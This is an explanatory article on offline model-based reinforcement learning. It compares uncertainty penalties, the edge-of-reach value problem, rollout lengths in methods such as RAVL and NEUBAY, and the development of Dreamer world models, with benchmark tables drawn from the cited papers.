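A prediction can be uncertain because the log contains too few examples, or because the outcome is random, as when a wet floor makes the robot skid a different distance each time. More data would show where an untried turn leads, but it wouldn't make the distance of each skid predictable. Researchers call uncertainty from lack of data epistemic and uncertainty from randomness aleatoric.

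An ensemble gives a rough measure of each. Its networks start from different random weights and usually see the data in different orders. Plentiful data pulls them towards the same prediction, but on unfamiliar inputs they are free to differ, so a wide gap between their predicted means suggests a lack of data. Each network also predicts a standard deviation, which is meant to capture randomness. The ensemble variance adds the two together:

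ensemble variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means

Suppose three networks predict how many meters the robot will move:

| Situation | Predicted means | Predicted standard deviation | MOPO's measure (largest standard deviation) | MOReL's measure (largest gap between means) | Ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor, often recorded | 2, 2, 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
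| Untried turn | 1, 2, 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.82 |

MOPO would penalize the wet floor three times as heavily as the untried turn, even though the log shows exactly how the robot skids.

This weakness is less visible on the usual benchmarks, because their simulated robots move without random noise. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024) point out in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a model of such a system may still predict a spread of outcomes because of its own estimation error. MOPO's measure can therefore detect a poor fit on these benchmarks. In an environment with real randomness, it would mix estimation error with that randomness.

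### Comparing the estimates with real errors

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared six penalties with the model's true error on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Besides the measures in the table above, it tested the ensemble variance itself and two penalties that compare the networks' full probability distributions.

In the first test, models were trained on one D4RL dataset and tested on others that different policies had collected. The second test was closer to what happens in offline training. Policies were trained in the model without any penalty, and the five whose returns the model overestimated most were selected. These policies were run in the model, and each imagined state and action was loaded into the simulator to record the true next state. This shows how well a penalty detects the errors that a policy exploits.

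The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the penalty ranks all the errors correctly and 0 means it does no better than chance.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | Hopper, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
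| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation did best or tied for best in every column, but its lead over MOPO's and MOReL's measures was small. On HalfCheetah, all the useful penalties did much worse on the exploiting policies than on other datasets. Training subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the penalty must also be the right size, and linear correlations were lower. The highest for exploiting policies was 0.55, so the penalty accounted for about 30% of the variation in the error.

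Large errors tended to come in isolated spikes, after which a rollout could return to realistic states. Lu and colleagues therefore tested how well the penalties detected these spikes. For the largest 10% of errors, the ensemble standard deviation was higher for a randomly chosen spike than for a randomly chosen ordinary step 90% of the time. For the largest 1%, this rose to 93%, but because such errors are rare, only about a quarter of the flagged steps were real spikes, averaged over possible thresholds. In a method like MOReL, each false alarm cuts off a rollout that might have been useful.

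The penalties were worse at detecting how far a state and action were from the recorded data. For the largest 10%, the figure for the ensemble standard deviation was 79%. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a model can be accurate far from its data, and a penalty on error leaves the policy free to use those accurate predictions. Lu and colleagues suggest that this freedom may explain why model-based methods succeed.

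### How much depends on tuning

Lu and colleagues then tested how much better settings could improve MOPO. In their own run, the original method averaged 34.2 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets. When they switched to the ensemble standard deviation, used 20-step rollouts and let the algorithm adjust the penalty's weight, the average rose to 49.0. They used the same settings on every dataset, including those for Walker2d, which they had not used in their analysis.

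An automated search for each dataset over the type of penalty, its weight, the rollout length and the number of networks raised the average to 65.2, with statistically significant gains on 9 of the 12 datasets. The best weights ranged from 0.21 to 39.08 and the best rollout lengths from 5 to 47 steps, so good settings for one dataset could be poor for another. The search selected one of the two ensemble penalties on nine datasets and MOPO's penalty on three.

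One of those three was the medium-expert Hopper data, where the original MOPO had done worse than the same method without a penalty. Keeping MOPO's uncertainty measure but using 12 networks, a penalty weight of 39.08 and 43-step rollouts raised the score from 24.9 to 105.8, so MOPO's poor result came more from its settings than from how it measured uncertainty.

A developer with only a fixed dataset can't expect the same improvement, because they have no simulator in which to compare settings. The 49.0 average is closer to what such a developer could achieve, although researchers with a simulator also chose the settings behind that result.

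The tuned method still did worse than the model-free method CQL on expert data for a simulated hand that manipulates a pen, scoring 50.6 to CQL's 107.0. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model failed to capture rare rewards.

### COMBO lowers the values of imagined actions

Yu, Kumar and colleagues, in *COMBO*, argue that offline model-based learning doesn't need uncertainty estimates at all. COMBO trains its value network on a mixture of recorded and imagined transitions, as MOPO does, but adds a term to the training loss:

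β × (average Q on imagined state-action pairs − average Q on recorded pairs)

Minimizing this term pushes values down in the imagined rollouts and up in the log. If a pair is equally common in both, the pushes cancel. Setting the derivative of the full loss to zero shows the net effect on each pair:

new Q = usual target − β(ρ − d)/m

Here ρ is the pair's share of the imagined data, d is its share of the recorded data, and m is its share of the training mixture.

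No recorded trip turns right at the junction, so d is 0. If half of each training batch is imagined, m is half of ρ, and the value of turning right falls by 2β. With β = 0.2, the model's false estimate of 0.94 becomes 0.54, below the left turn's 0.8, and the policy turns left. The reduction would be just as large if the passage were real. COMBO doesn't need to estimate the model's error, but without that estimate it can't exempt accurate predictions from the reduction.

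Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove, without assuming an error estimator, that COMBO's value estimates are a lower bound on the policy's real value. They also report that uncertainty estimates were inaccurate in their tests, especially when the policy had to generalize to new behavior. However, Lu and colleagues list an average score of 64.1 for COMBO, almost the same as the score for their tuned version of MOPO. At least on the locomotion tasks, much of COMBO's original advantage may have come from MOPO's poor settings.

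### RAMBO trains the model against the policy

RAMBO (Rigter et al., 2022) trains the policy and the world model against each other. It updates the policy to raise its return in the model, and updates the model to lower that return while still fitting the logged data.

The log limits how much the model can change. If thousands of recorded trips show that a left turn leads to the next aisle, predicting a crash there would fit the data badly. Predicting a dead end after an untried right turn barely worsens the fit, so training can push the model toward that prediction. RAMBO therefore needs no separate uncertainty estimate, but it does need a good balance between fitting the data and lowering the return. With too much weight on lowering the return, the model could predict bad outcomes even for actions that the log shows to be safe.

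### MOBILE measures disagreement about value

If the networks predict different battery charges for the robot on a short trip, MOReL's detector may end the rollout even though the robot would make the same delivery with any of those charges.

MOBILE, introduced in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), measures disagreement about the value target instead. It computes the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) from each model's predicted next state and penalizes the spread of the targets. Suppose three models predict different battery charges, but the next states are worth 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. The standard deviation of the targets is about 0.01. If two models predict a clear passage worth 0.95 and one predicts a dead end worth 0.10, the standard deviation is about 0.40.

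In the MOBILE paper's tests, this measure was much closer to the true error in the value target than earlier penalties were. But like MOReL's detector, it misses mistakes that all the models share. The values it uses also come from a network that is still learning.

Sampling next states also adds noise. Akgül and colleagues pass the mean and variance of the predicted state through the value network instead of sampling. Their method learned faster than the sampling methods on many benchmark tasks but reached about the same final performance, which suggests that sampling noise mainly slows training.

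### Sampling models with a bias towards bad outcomes

In *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, Guo, Shao and Geng (2022) also object to subtracting uncertainty from the reward, because uncertain predictions may all lead to similar futures. Their method starts with a belief, a probability distribution over possible models. At each step it draws N candidate models from the belief, ranks them by how well the current policy would do afterwards, and uses the k-th worst. A larger N makes training more pessimistic, and a larger k makes it less so. With N = k = 1, the method is ordinary training in a randomly chosen model.

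Suppose the belief gives a 10% chance that the right turn leads to the dead end and a 90% chance that it leads to the passage. Under ordinary sampling, the turn's value is about 0.86, so the policy turns right. With N = 10 and k = 2, the method uses the dead end whenever at least two of the ten candidates predict it, which happens 26% of the time. The turn's value falls to about 0.72, so the policy turns left.

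This approach is less extreme than planning for the single worst model, because it still samples a range of outcomes. But if the belief assigns the dead end zero probability, no choice of N or k will make it appear. Developers who build the belief from an ensemble therefore still depend on its networks disagreeing where their predictions are unreliable.

Guo and colleagues report that their method clearly beat the previous best on 9 of 18 D4RL datasets without tuning its settings for each task. This is notable given how much tuning helped MOPO.

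### What the benchmark scores can settle

In the averages that Ni and colleagues compiled, MOBILE and VIPO scored about 10 and 13 points higher than the later run of MOPO, while COMBO and RAMBO scored slightly lower than MOPO. These results suggest that MOBILE's uncertainty measure is better than MOPO's, but they provide no evidence that avoiding uncertainty estimates is better than using them.

Comparing the average scores can't show how much of each score comes from the method's form of pessimism. The gap between the lowest and highest averages is about 17 points, whereas Lu and colleagues gained 31 points by tuning MOPO alone. The methods also differ in their training code and models, and VIPO's model alone improved MOPO's scores.

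### Detecting errors in video world models

The methods above mostly use small networks that predict positions and speeds. A large world model that predicts video takes much more compute to train, so a developer may not want to train several just to compare them. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for warning signs inside a single model. They use "hallucination" for a rollout that looks plausible but differs from what would really happen.

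They trained a model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks. It compresses each frame into a code, predicts the next code and turns that back into an image. They found three kinds of failure:

- The model misreads the scene, for example by redrawing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data.
- It largely ignores the action and predicts the same future whatever the agent does.
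- It predicts an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

Hansen and Wang use three warning signals that need no labels or extra training. The first turns a predicted code into an image and back, and measures how much the code changes. The second measures how much the prediction changes during the final steps of generating it, and the third measures how much it varies with the random seed. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, since busy scenes raise all three.

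On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal's rank correlation with rollout quality had a magnitude of about 0.80. Lu and colleagues found similar results for ensemble penalties on other datasets. But Hansen and Wang didn't test the signals on a policy that had learned to exploit the model, and it was with such a policy that the ensemble penalties got worse on HalfCheetah. The signals may detect ordinary errors well but still miss some that a policy would exploit.

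Hansen and Wang attribute hallucination mainly to poor data coverage. Sampling the existing data evenly across tasks, so that tasks with long videos no longer dominated, modestly improved predictions on the training tasks. It didn't improve image reconstruction on ten new tasks, where the quality score went from 17.4 to 17.2 decibels. Further training on 50 real episodes per task raised the score above 34 decibels, even when the agent in those episodes did nothing.

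### No limit on imagined practice

A developer who can't collect more data can still use every form of pessimism described here. MOPO changes the rewards in the model, COMBO and MOBILE change the value estimates, and RAMBO and Guo and colleagues' method change what happens after an action. All of them alter what the policy learns to prefer inside the model, but none limits the number of policy updates. For example, a developer can repeat COMBO's training loop any number of times with the same log.

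## How long can imagined rollouts be?

Most offline methods keep each imagined rollout very short, usually because the model's errors build up as a rollout continues. MOPO's rollouts lasted 1 or 5 steps on the D4RL robots, whose episodes can last 1,000 steps. But short rollouts cause a different problem, because they can stop in states whose values the training never corrects.

### How prediction errors build up

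In an imagined rollout, the model's prediction for one step becomes its input for the next. Errors therefore build up from step to step, which researchers call compounding error. If the model places a warehouse robot a centimeter too far to the left, its next prediction starts from the wrong place and adds a new error.

How fast the error grows depends on the robot and its surroundings. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error of ε. After t steps, the total is

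ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)

With ε = 1 cm, this gives:

| L | After 5 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 cm | 9.9 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 5 cm | 50 cm | 1 m |
| 1.05 | 5.5 cm | 2.1 m | 26 m |

A robot that steers itself back to the middle of the aisle shrinks old errors, so its L is below 1. A robot hopping on one leg may have an L above 1, because a small lean soon becomes a larger one. The errors in the three cases are similar after 5 steps but very different after 100. Errors can also grow faster than the formula predicts, because the model probably makes larger errors once the imagined robot has drifted away from the recorded trips.

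Janner and colleagues kept MBPO's rollouts short for this reason, and MOPO adopted the same design. Ni and colleagues say rollouts are typically 1 to 20 steps long in both online and offline work. MOReL was an early exception, with rollouts of up to 500 steps, but it ended them wherever its networks' predictions disagreed.

### What happens with a perfect model

If model error were the only obstacle, these methods should do best with a perfect model. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. The policy still trained on short rollouts from recorded states, but every prediction was correct.

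The table shows their D4RL scores for MOBILE, which penalizes disagreement about value, and for RAVL, their own method.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, HalfCheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Mixed, HalfCheetah | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Medium-expert, HalfCheetah | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
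| Medium, Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Mixed, Hopper | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Medium-expert, Hopper | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Medium, Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Mixed, Walker2d | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Medium-expert, Walker2d | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With the true dynamics, MOBILE's score fell on eight of the nine datasets and ended below 20 on five. Its average dropped from 96.7 to 38.5. Scores fell much less on HalfCheetah than on the other two robots, but one HalfCheetah entry may be a misprint. The medium and mixed datasets have identical scores and spreads under the true dynamics, and the 7% fall listed for the medium data doesn't match the scores.

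Sims and colleagues argue that the result applies to every method with an uncertainty penalty. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO and MOBILE become zero and the two methods reduce to the same unpenalized procedure. In another test, Sims and colleagues blended a learned model's predictions with the true outcomes on the medium-expert Walker2d data, and MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate.

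However, the experiment doesn't show what would happen to every earlier method. MOReL's original code used much longer rollouts and a different training algorithm. COMBO lowers the values of imagined actions even when the model is perfect, so its pessimism would remain.

### Values that training never corrects

The cause is how the value network learns from short rollouts. For example, suppose the robot can drive from place A on the warehouse floor to place B, and from B to place C. It can't earn any reward on the way or afterwards, so the true value of each place is 0. Of the three, only A is in the log. Every rollout starts at A and lasts two steps.

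Each rollout produces two transitions, one from A to B and one from B to C. An update changes the value of the state where a transition starts, using the value of the state where it ends. If the untrained network happens to output 10 for C, the updates give

value of B = 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

value of A = 0 + 0.99 × 9.9 = 9.801

No transition starts at C, so no update checks its estimated value of 10 against what happens there. The value of A is therefore wrong by 9.801, even though the model predicted both steps perfectly. More rollouts would only repeat the same two transitions. If another route from A led to a delivery worth 0.9, the policy would drive towards C instead.

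Sims and colleagues call C an edge-of-reach state, meaning some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier. They show that an error of ε in the value of such a state leads to an error of γᵏ⁻ᵗε at step t of a k-step rollout. In the example, k is 2, so the error is multiplied by 0.99 at B and by 0.99² at A.

If each state had its own table entry, the errors would stay at these levels. But a neural network uses the same weights for every state, so raising the values of A and B can also raise the value of C. The next updates then copy a larger number back to A and B, and the values can keep growing.

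Sims and colleagues observed this growth on the medium-expert Walker2d data, using a learned model without a penalty. The estimated values passed 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of around 10⁸ per step. The policy's rewards averaged 3.96 both in the model and under the true dynamics, so model exploitation can't account for the estimates.

They then isolated the cause in a simple environment where each action moves a point across a plane. The true task lasts 30 steps, but they trained the policy on 10-step rollouts with perfect predictions. Returns rose for the first 25 epochs (rounds of training). The policy then began to move toward places it had not visited, and after about 160 epochs it was reaching edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. The final policy went to an arbitrary spot at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

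When Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values at the edge-of-reach states alone, affecting only 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task. This result is strong evidence that these few states caused the collapse. Developers normally can't apply this correction because they don't know the correct values.

The problem resembles the failure of ordinary off-policy learning on a fixed log, where the policy's preferred action may be missing from the data, so errors in its estimated value go uncorrected. In a world model, the current policy generates the data, so its actions are present, but the data still has gaps because some of the states where rollouts end never appear as starting points.

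### RAVL uses the lowest value estimate

Sims and colleagues' remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), applies pessimism to the values instead of the model. It trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

target = r + γ × lowest estimate of Q(s′, π(s′))

At C, three untrained networks might output 10, 2 and −3. RAVL uses −3, so the target for B is −2.97, and training does not steer the policy there. At a state that often appears as a starting point, the networks learn from the same targets and nearly agree, so taking the lowest estimate changes little. RAVL used 10 value networks on most datasets and 30 on the medium-expert Hopper data. It also added a training term to keep the networks from becoming too similar.

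RAVL averaged 96.0 on the nine datasets in the table with the true dynamics and 93.8 with a learned model. It kept the same short rollouts of 1 or 5 steps, so a method can avoid the edge-of-reach problem without longer rollouts.

With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE. On all but the medium-expert datasets, it needed about a third as many epochs, which cut its total running time by about 70%.

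RAVL's use of the lowest estimate comes from EDAC, a model-free method that averages 76.0 on the same datasets. The world model therefore adds little on average, but it helps considerably on HalfCheetah, where RAVL scored 78.7 to EDAC's 65.9 on the medium data and 74.9 to 61.3 on the mixed data. EDAC's value networks give different estimates for any action that is unusual in the log. RAVL's networks differ mainly on states that its rollouts rarely start from, which leaves the policy freer to depart from the recorded behavior.

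Sims and colleagues also suggest why the older penalties work. Model uncertainty tends to be higher far from the logged data, where edge-of-reach states are also more likely, so a penalty on uncertainty happens to keep the policy away from them. They found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's value networks on three datasets. These modest correlations suggest some overlap, but they don't show that the penalties work mainly this way.

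Model error can still matter. Sims and colleagues note that the edge-of-reach problem dominates on the D4RL robots because learned models of them are very accurate over short rollouts, but that model error and the edge-of-reach problem could occur together elsewhere. On tasks where the policy sees only images, they kept a penalty on model uncertainty alongside RAVL because it improved the results.

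### Why a longer rollout reduces the error

Longer rollouts offer another way to deal with untrained values. Repeating the update along a rollout of H steps gives the starting state a value of

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴ × (estimated value of the last state)

The estimate at the end is the part that training may never have corrected, and its weight shrinks as H grows. With γ = 0.99, the weights are:

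| Rollout length | Weight of the last value | Error from a false value of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.951 | 9.51 |
| 20 steps | 0.818 | 8.18 |
| 64 steps | 0.526 | 5.26 |
| 256 steps | 0.076 | 0.76 |
| 512 steps | 0.006 | 0.06 |

Lengthening rollouts from 5 steps to 20 helps only a little. It helps most at the start of the rollout, because a state one step before the end still receives 99% of the error.

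However, the rewards in the sum come from the model, so a longer rollout exposes them to more compounding error. Ni and colleagues argue that a longer rollout is still worthwhile if the model's rewards remain more accurate than the uncorrected value at the end. Their method NEUBAY, presented at ICML 2026, relies on this tradeoff instead of a penalty.

### How NEUBAY trains without a penalty

NEUBAY trains a policy to do well on average across the environments that could have produced the data. The Bayesian posterior is the probability distribution over these environments, given the data. Ni and colleagues approximate it by training 128 networks, keeping the 100 with the lowest error on held-out data, and weighting them equally.

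Each imagined rollout uses one of these networks from start to finish, whereas MBPO-style methods switch networks at random from step to step. The network stays fixed because the policy has to learn to recognize which environment it is in and adapt to it. NEUBAY's policy therefore uses a recurrent network to summarize the states, actions and rewards so far. When a rollout starts partway through a recorded trajectory, the recurrent network also processes the recorded steps before that point.

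Ni and colleagues measured the advantage of memory on a two-armed bandit, a problem with two slot machines. The dataset contained 1,000 plays of one machine, which pays out half the time, and the trained networks' uncertainty was about ten times as high for the other machine.

Each test episode lasted 100 plays, and the unknown machine's chance of paying out ranged from 1% to 99% across tests. The policy without a penalty did slightly worse than the penalized one when the unknown machine paid out less often than the other machine, because it spent some plays trying the unknown one, but it did much better when the unknown machine paid out more often.

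If ten plays are enough to judge the machine, trying one that pays 1% of the time loses the policy about 5 of the 50 payouts it could have expected. Finding one that pays 99% of the time raises the total from about 50 to nearly 99. The policy discovers this without any change to its weights. In a bad trial, a robot could collide with something, and Ni and colleagues suggest restoring a penalty when safety is critical.

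### Keeping long rollouts accurate

Errors don't compound with slot machines, since one play doesn't affect the next. For robots, NEUBAY limits compounding error with its stopping rule, which ends a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the data.

Earlier methods also ended rollouts where uncertainty was high, but they set a low maximum length as well. Ni and colleagues list maximums of 5, 10 and 16 steps for several of these methods, and about 50 for one from 2025. NEUBAY has no maximum other than the length of the task.

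It also uses layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside each network to a fixed size at every step. This limits how far one prediction can move the imagined robot, so its distance from the starting point grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. On the medium-expert HalfCheetah data, predictions without layer normalization became unrealistically large after about 10 steps, while those with it stayed within bounds. Layer normalization limits how large the errors can get, but the predictions can still be wrong.

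With these changes, NEUBAY's rollouts became much longer than usual in the field. Ni and colleagues measured them on 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. On 21 of these tasks, the 75th-percentile length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000 steps.

To test whether rollout length mattered, they made the stopping rule stricter. The standard rule allows any level of disagreement found in the data. The strictest version stopped a rollout when disagreement exceeded the 90th percentile of the recorded steps. If imagined steps were as uncertain as recorded ones, rollouts under this rule would last about 10 steps on average.

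| Share of recorded steps below the stopping threshold | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | AntMaze (four tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 99.9% | 69.6 | 58.8 | 35.8 |
| 99% | 45.1 | 36.3 | 38.4 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 16.7 | 32.7 |

Under the strictest rule, scores fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets. In these cases, the estimated values were far higher than the policy's real performance, as expected from the analysis of untrained values. The effect was much weaker on AntMaze, so short rollouts were not the main difficulty there.

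The other parts of the method helped less consistently. Using 5 networks instead of 100 reduced the D4RL locomotion average from 80.1 to 65.9. Removing the policy's memory reduced the D4RL average from 80.1 to 75.8, but slightly raised the average on NeoRL, another set of tasks with similar robots, from 64.7 to 66.8.

### Where pessimistic methods still win

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets and compared its scores with published scores for other methods. It had the best average score on 7 of them, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. On the medium Walker2d data, for example, it scored 106.4, while the best earlier method scored 95.5. On a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, the scores were 91.3 and 74.1.

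Averaged over each group of tasks, however, the best pessimistic method did better every time:

| Group | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best other model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit, a simulated hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

The type of data explains much of the variation. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-scoring behavior, and on 5 of the 7 with better behavior and moderate coverage. But it was among the best on only 3 of the 15 datasets with better behavior and narrow coverage.

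The medium Hopper data are narrow because they come from a single policy. NEUBAY scored 54.2 on them, about half the 110.8 scored by MoMo, which measures uncertainty differently. The AntMaze recordings are also narrow, because a route planner kept the robot in certain corridors. Ni and colleagues suspect that their ensemble represents the possible environments poorly when the data are this limited. In such cases, staying close to the recorded behavior may work better, especially if that behavior is already fairly good.

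### Adjusting the rollout length while training the model

Rollout length also matters when training the world model itself. Many models learn to predict one step at a time from recorded states. Others train on rollouts of many steps, with each prediction used as the input for the next, to limit compounding error. Early in training, the later steps of these rollouts are too inaccurate to teach the model much but still take computing time.

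Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, stop each imagined rollout when five prediction networks with a shared core disagree too much. They set the threshold from the disagreement measured during a short initial phase. As the model improves, disagreement falls and the rollouts lengthen, up to 32 steps.

They tested the method on about six million recorded steps from a simulation of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. The errors below are in standard deviations of the data. The last column gives the number of prediction steps that fixed 32-step training used and the number that the other two schedules needed to match its accuracy.

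| Length of practice sequences | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Prediction steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Mostly 8 | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive schedule used 72% fewer prediction steps than the fixed 32-step schedule and gave the lowest error over 160 steps. Training on 8 steps gave the best predictions over 32 steps, but its errors grew faster after that.

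Measuring uncertainty was useful mainly for finding a good schedule of sequence lengths. When Zymla and colleagues recorded the lengths from an adaptive run and replayed them without checking uncertainty, the model was just as accurate. The gain therefore came from starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them.

The better model did not clearly improve the policies trained inside it. The imagined rollouts in those tests lasted up to 160 steps. A policy without an uncertainty penalty earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states, and a larger penalty narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated returns. At this length, the penalty reduced model exploitation, which Sims and colleagues had found to be a minor problem in short rollouts.

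### Are short rollouts necessary?

Imagined rollouts don't have to be short. MOReL and NEUBAY trained policies on rollouts of hundreds of steps, and Ni and colleagues describe a 2026 method, ADM-v2, that uses an uncertainty penalty and runs rollouts for the full 1,000 steps of the D4RL locomotion tasks. The extra computation is manageable. For one HalfCheetah dataset, NEUBAY took about 6 hours to train the models and 4.4 hours to train the policy on a single graphics processor.

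Rollout length affects which safeguards a method needs. Short rollouts need some protection against untrained values, such as RAVL's use of the lowest value estimate or a penalty that happens to have the same effect. Long rollouts reduce that problem but need an accurate model, and either a penalty or a rule for stopping when the model becomes unreliable. Ni and colleagues report that ADM-v2 benefited most from long rollouts when its penalty was strong, and that very long rollouts could lower its scores when the penalty was light.

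The dataset's coverage limits a rollout more firmly than the number of steps does. If the model has learned a task well, the policy can train on rollouts that cover most of an episode, while 5-step rollouts keep it close to recorded states. But if the dataset contains nothing from beyond a turn, any steps a longer rollout adds past that turn are guesses.

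## How does Dreamer train in imagination, and what did it learn from fixed data alone?

The D4RL locomotion tasks give the agent the robot's joint positions and speeds directly, so a small network can predict the next state. An agent that sees only a screen needs a world model that can predict images. Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed Dreamer, a series of agents that learn by acting inside such a model. The first three versions kept collecting real experience while they trained. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to play the video game Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings and found diamonds in 0.7% of its test games.

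### An agent trained in its own simulator

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) described an important forerunner of Dreamer, an agent that learned to play a scene from the video game Doom without practising in the game itself. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent dodges them by moving left or right. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

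Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played by a random policy. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. Together, these networks formed a playable simulator. The policy trained in it had only 1,088 weights, which turned the compressed frame and the predicting network's memory into an action. An evolutionary algorithm tried many sets of weights in the simulator and favored those that kept the agent alive longest. It scored each set on whole imagined games, so it needed no value estimates.

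In early experiments, the policy learned tricks that worked only in the imagined game. It found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting, and it could make a fireball vanish as it formed. Ha and Schmidhuber note that such tricks were easier to find because the policy could read the simulator's internal memory, as if a player could see inside the game's software.

They responded by making the simulator more random. Their network predicts several possible next frames with a probability for each, and a temperature setting controls how often it picks the less likely ones. At a very low temperature, the imagined monsters never fire. At a higher one, fireballs appear and move less predictably, so a trick that works in one imagined game may fail in the next.

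| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policy survived almost to the end of the imagined game but scored slightly below a random policy's average of 210 in the real one. At a temperature of 1.15, it beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820.

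A developer who trusted the simulator's scores would have picked the worst temperature in the table. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best one because they tested each policy in 100 real games, so comparing temperatures required new real data even though training the policy did not. Raising the temperature is also less targeted than MOPO's penalty, because it makes the whole simulator harder, including the parts that were already accurate.

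### Dreamer 1 to 3 kept collecting real experience

Dreamer replaced the evolutionary search with reinforcement learning. It trains a policy (the actor) and a value network (the critic) together on imagined rollouts. The first version appeared in 2019 and the second in 2020. According to *Dream to Explore* (2021), the second version reached human-level performance on Atari games.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Dreamer 3. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens in a replay buffer. It uses the buffer to train a world model that predicts compressed frames, rewards and whether the episode will continue. It then imagines 16-step rollouts from stored moments and uses them to update the actor and critic. The agent keeps acting during training, so the buffer keeps filling with the results of its latest behavior.

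Dreamer 3 outperformed specialized algorithms across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a hand-designed series of easier tasks. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make progressively better pickaxes, smelt iron and dig deep underground. Every Dreamer 3 agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps.

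Dreamer 3 achieved that result online, training on data from its own play. Its 100 million steps come to about 1,390 hours at Minecraft's 20 steps per second. If the world model wrongly predicted what was inside a cave, the agent could walk in, and the next round of training would include the real frames. The result therefore doesn't show that a policy can learn the task from data fixed in advance.

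Dreamer's world model can be trained without new interaction with the environment. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) trained Dreamer 3's world model from a fixed buffer, keeping the original architecture and training losses and changing only how the program loads and evaluates data. It is less clear whether a policy can improve inside a model that no new experience will correct.

### Dreamer 4 learns to predict video

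Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tested this on Minecraft. They used 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had collected from paid players for VPT, an earlier Minecraft agent. The recordings contain the video, the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of events such as mining a block. Training has three phases:

1. Train a network that compresses video, and a world model that predicts the compressed frames.
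2. Add a policy that copies the players and a reward model that recognizes completed tasks.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts.

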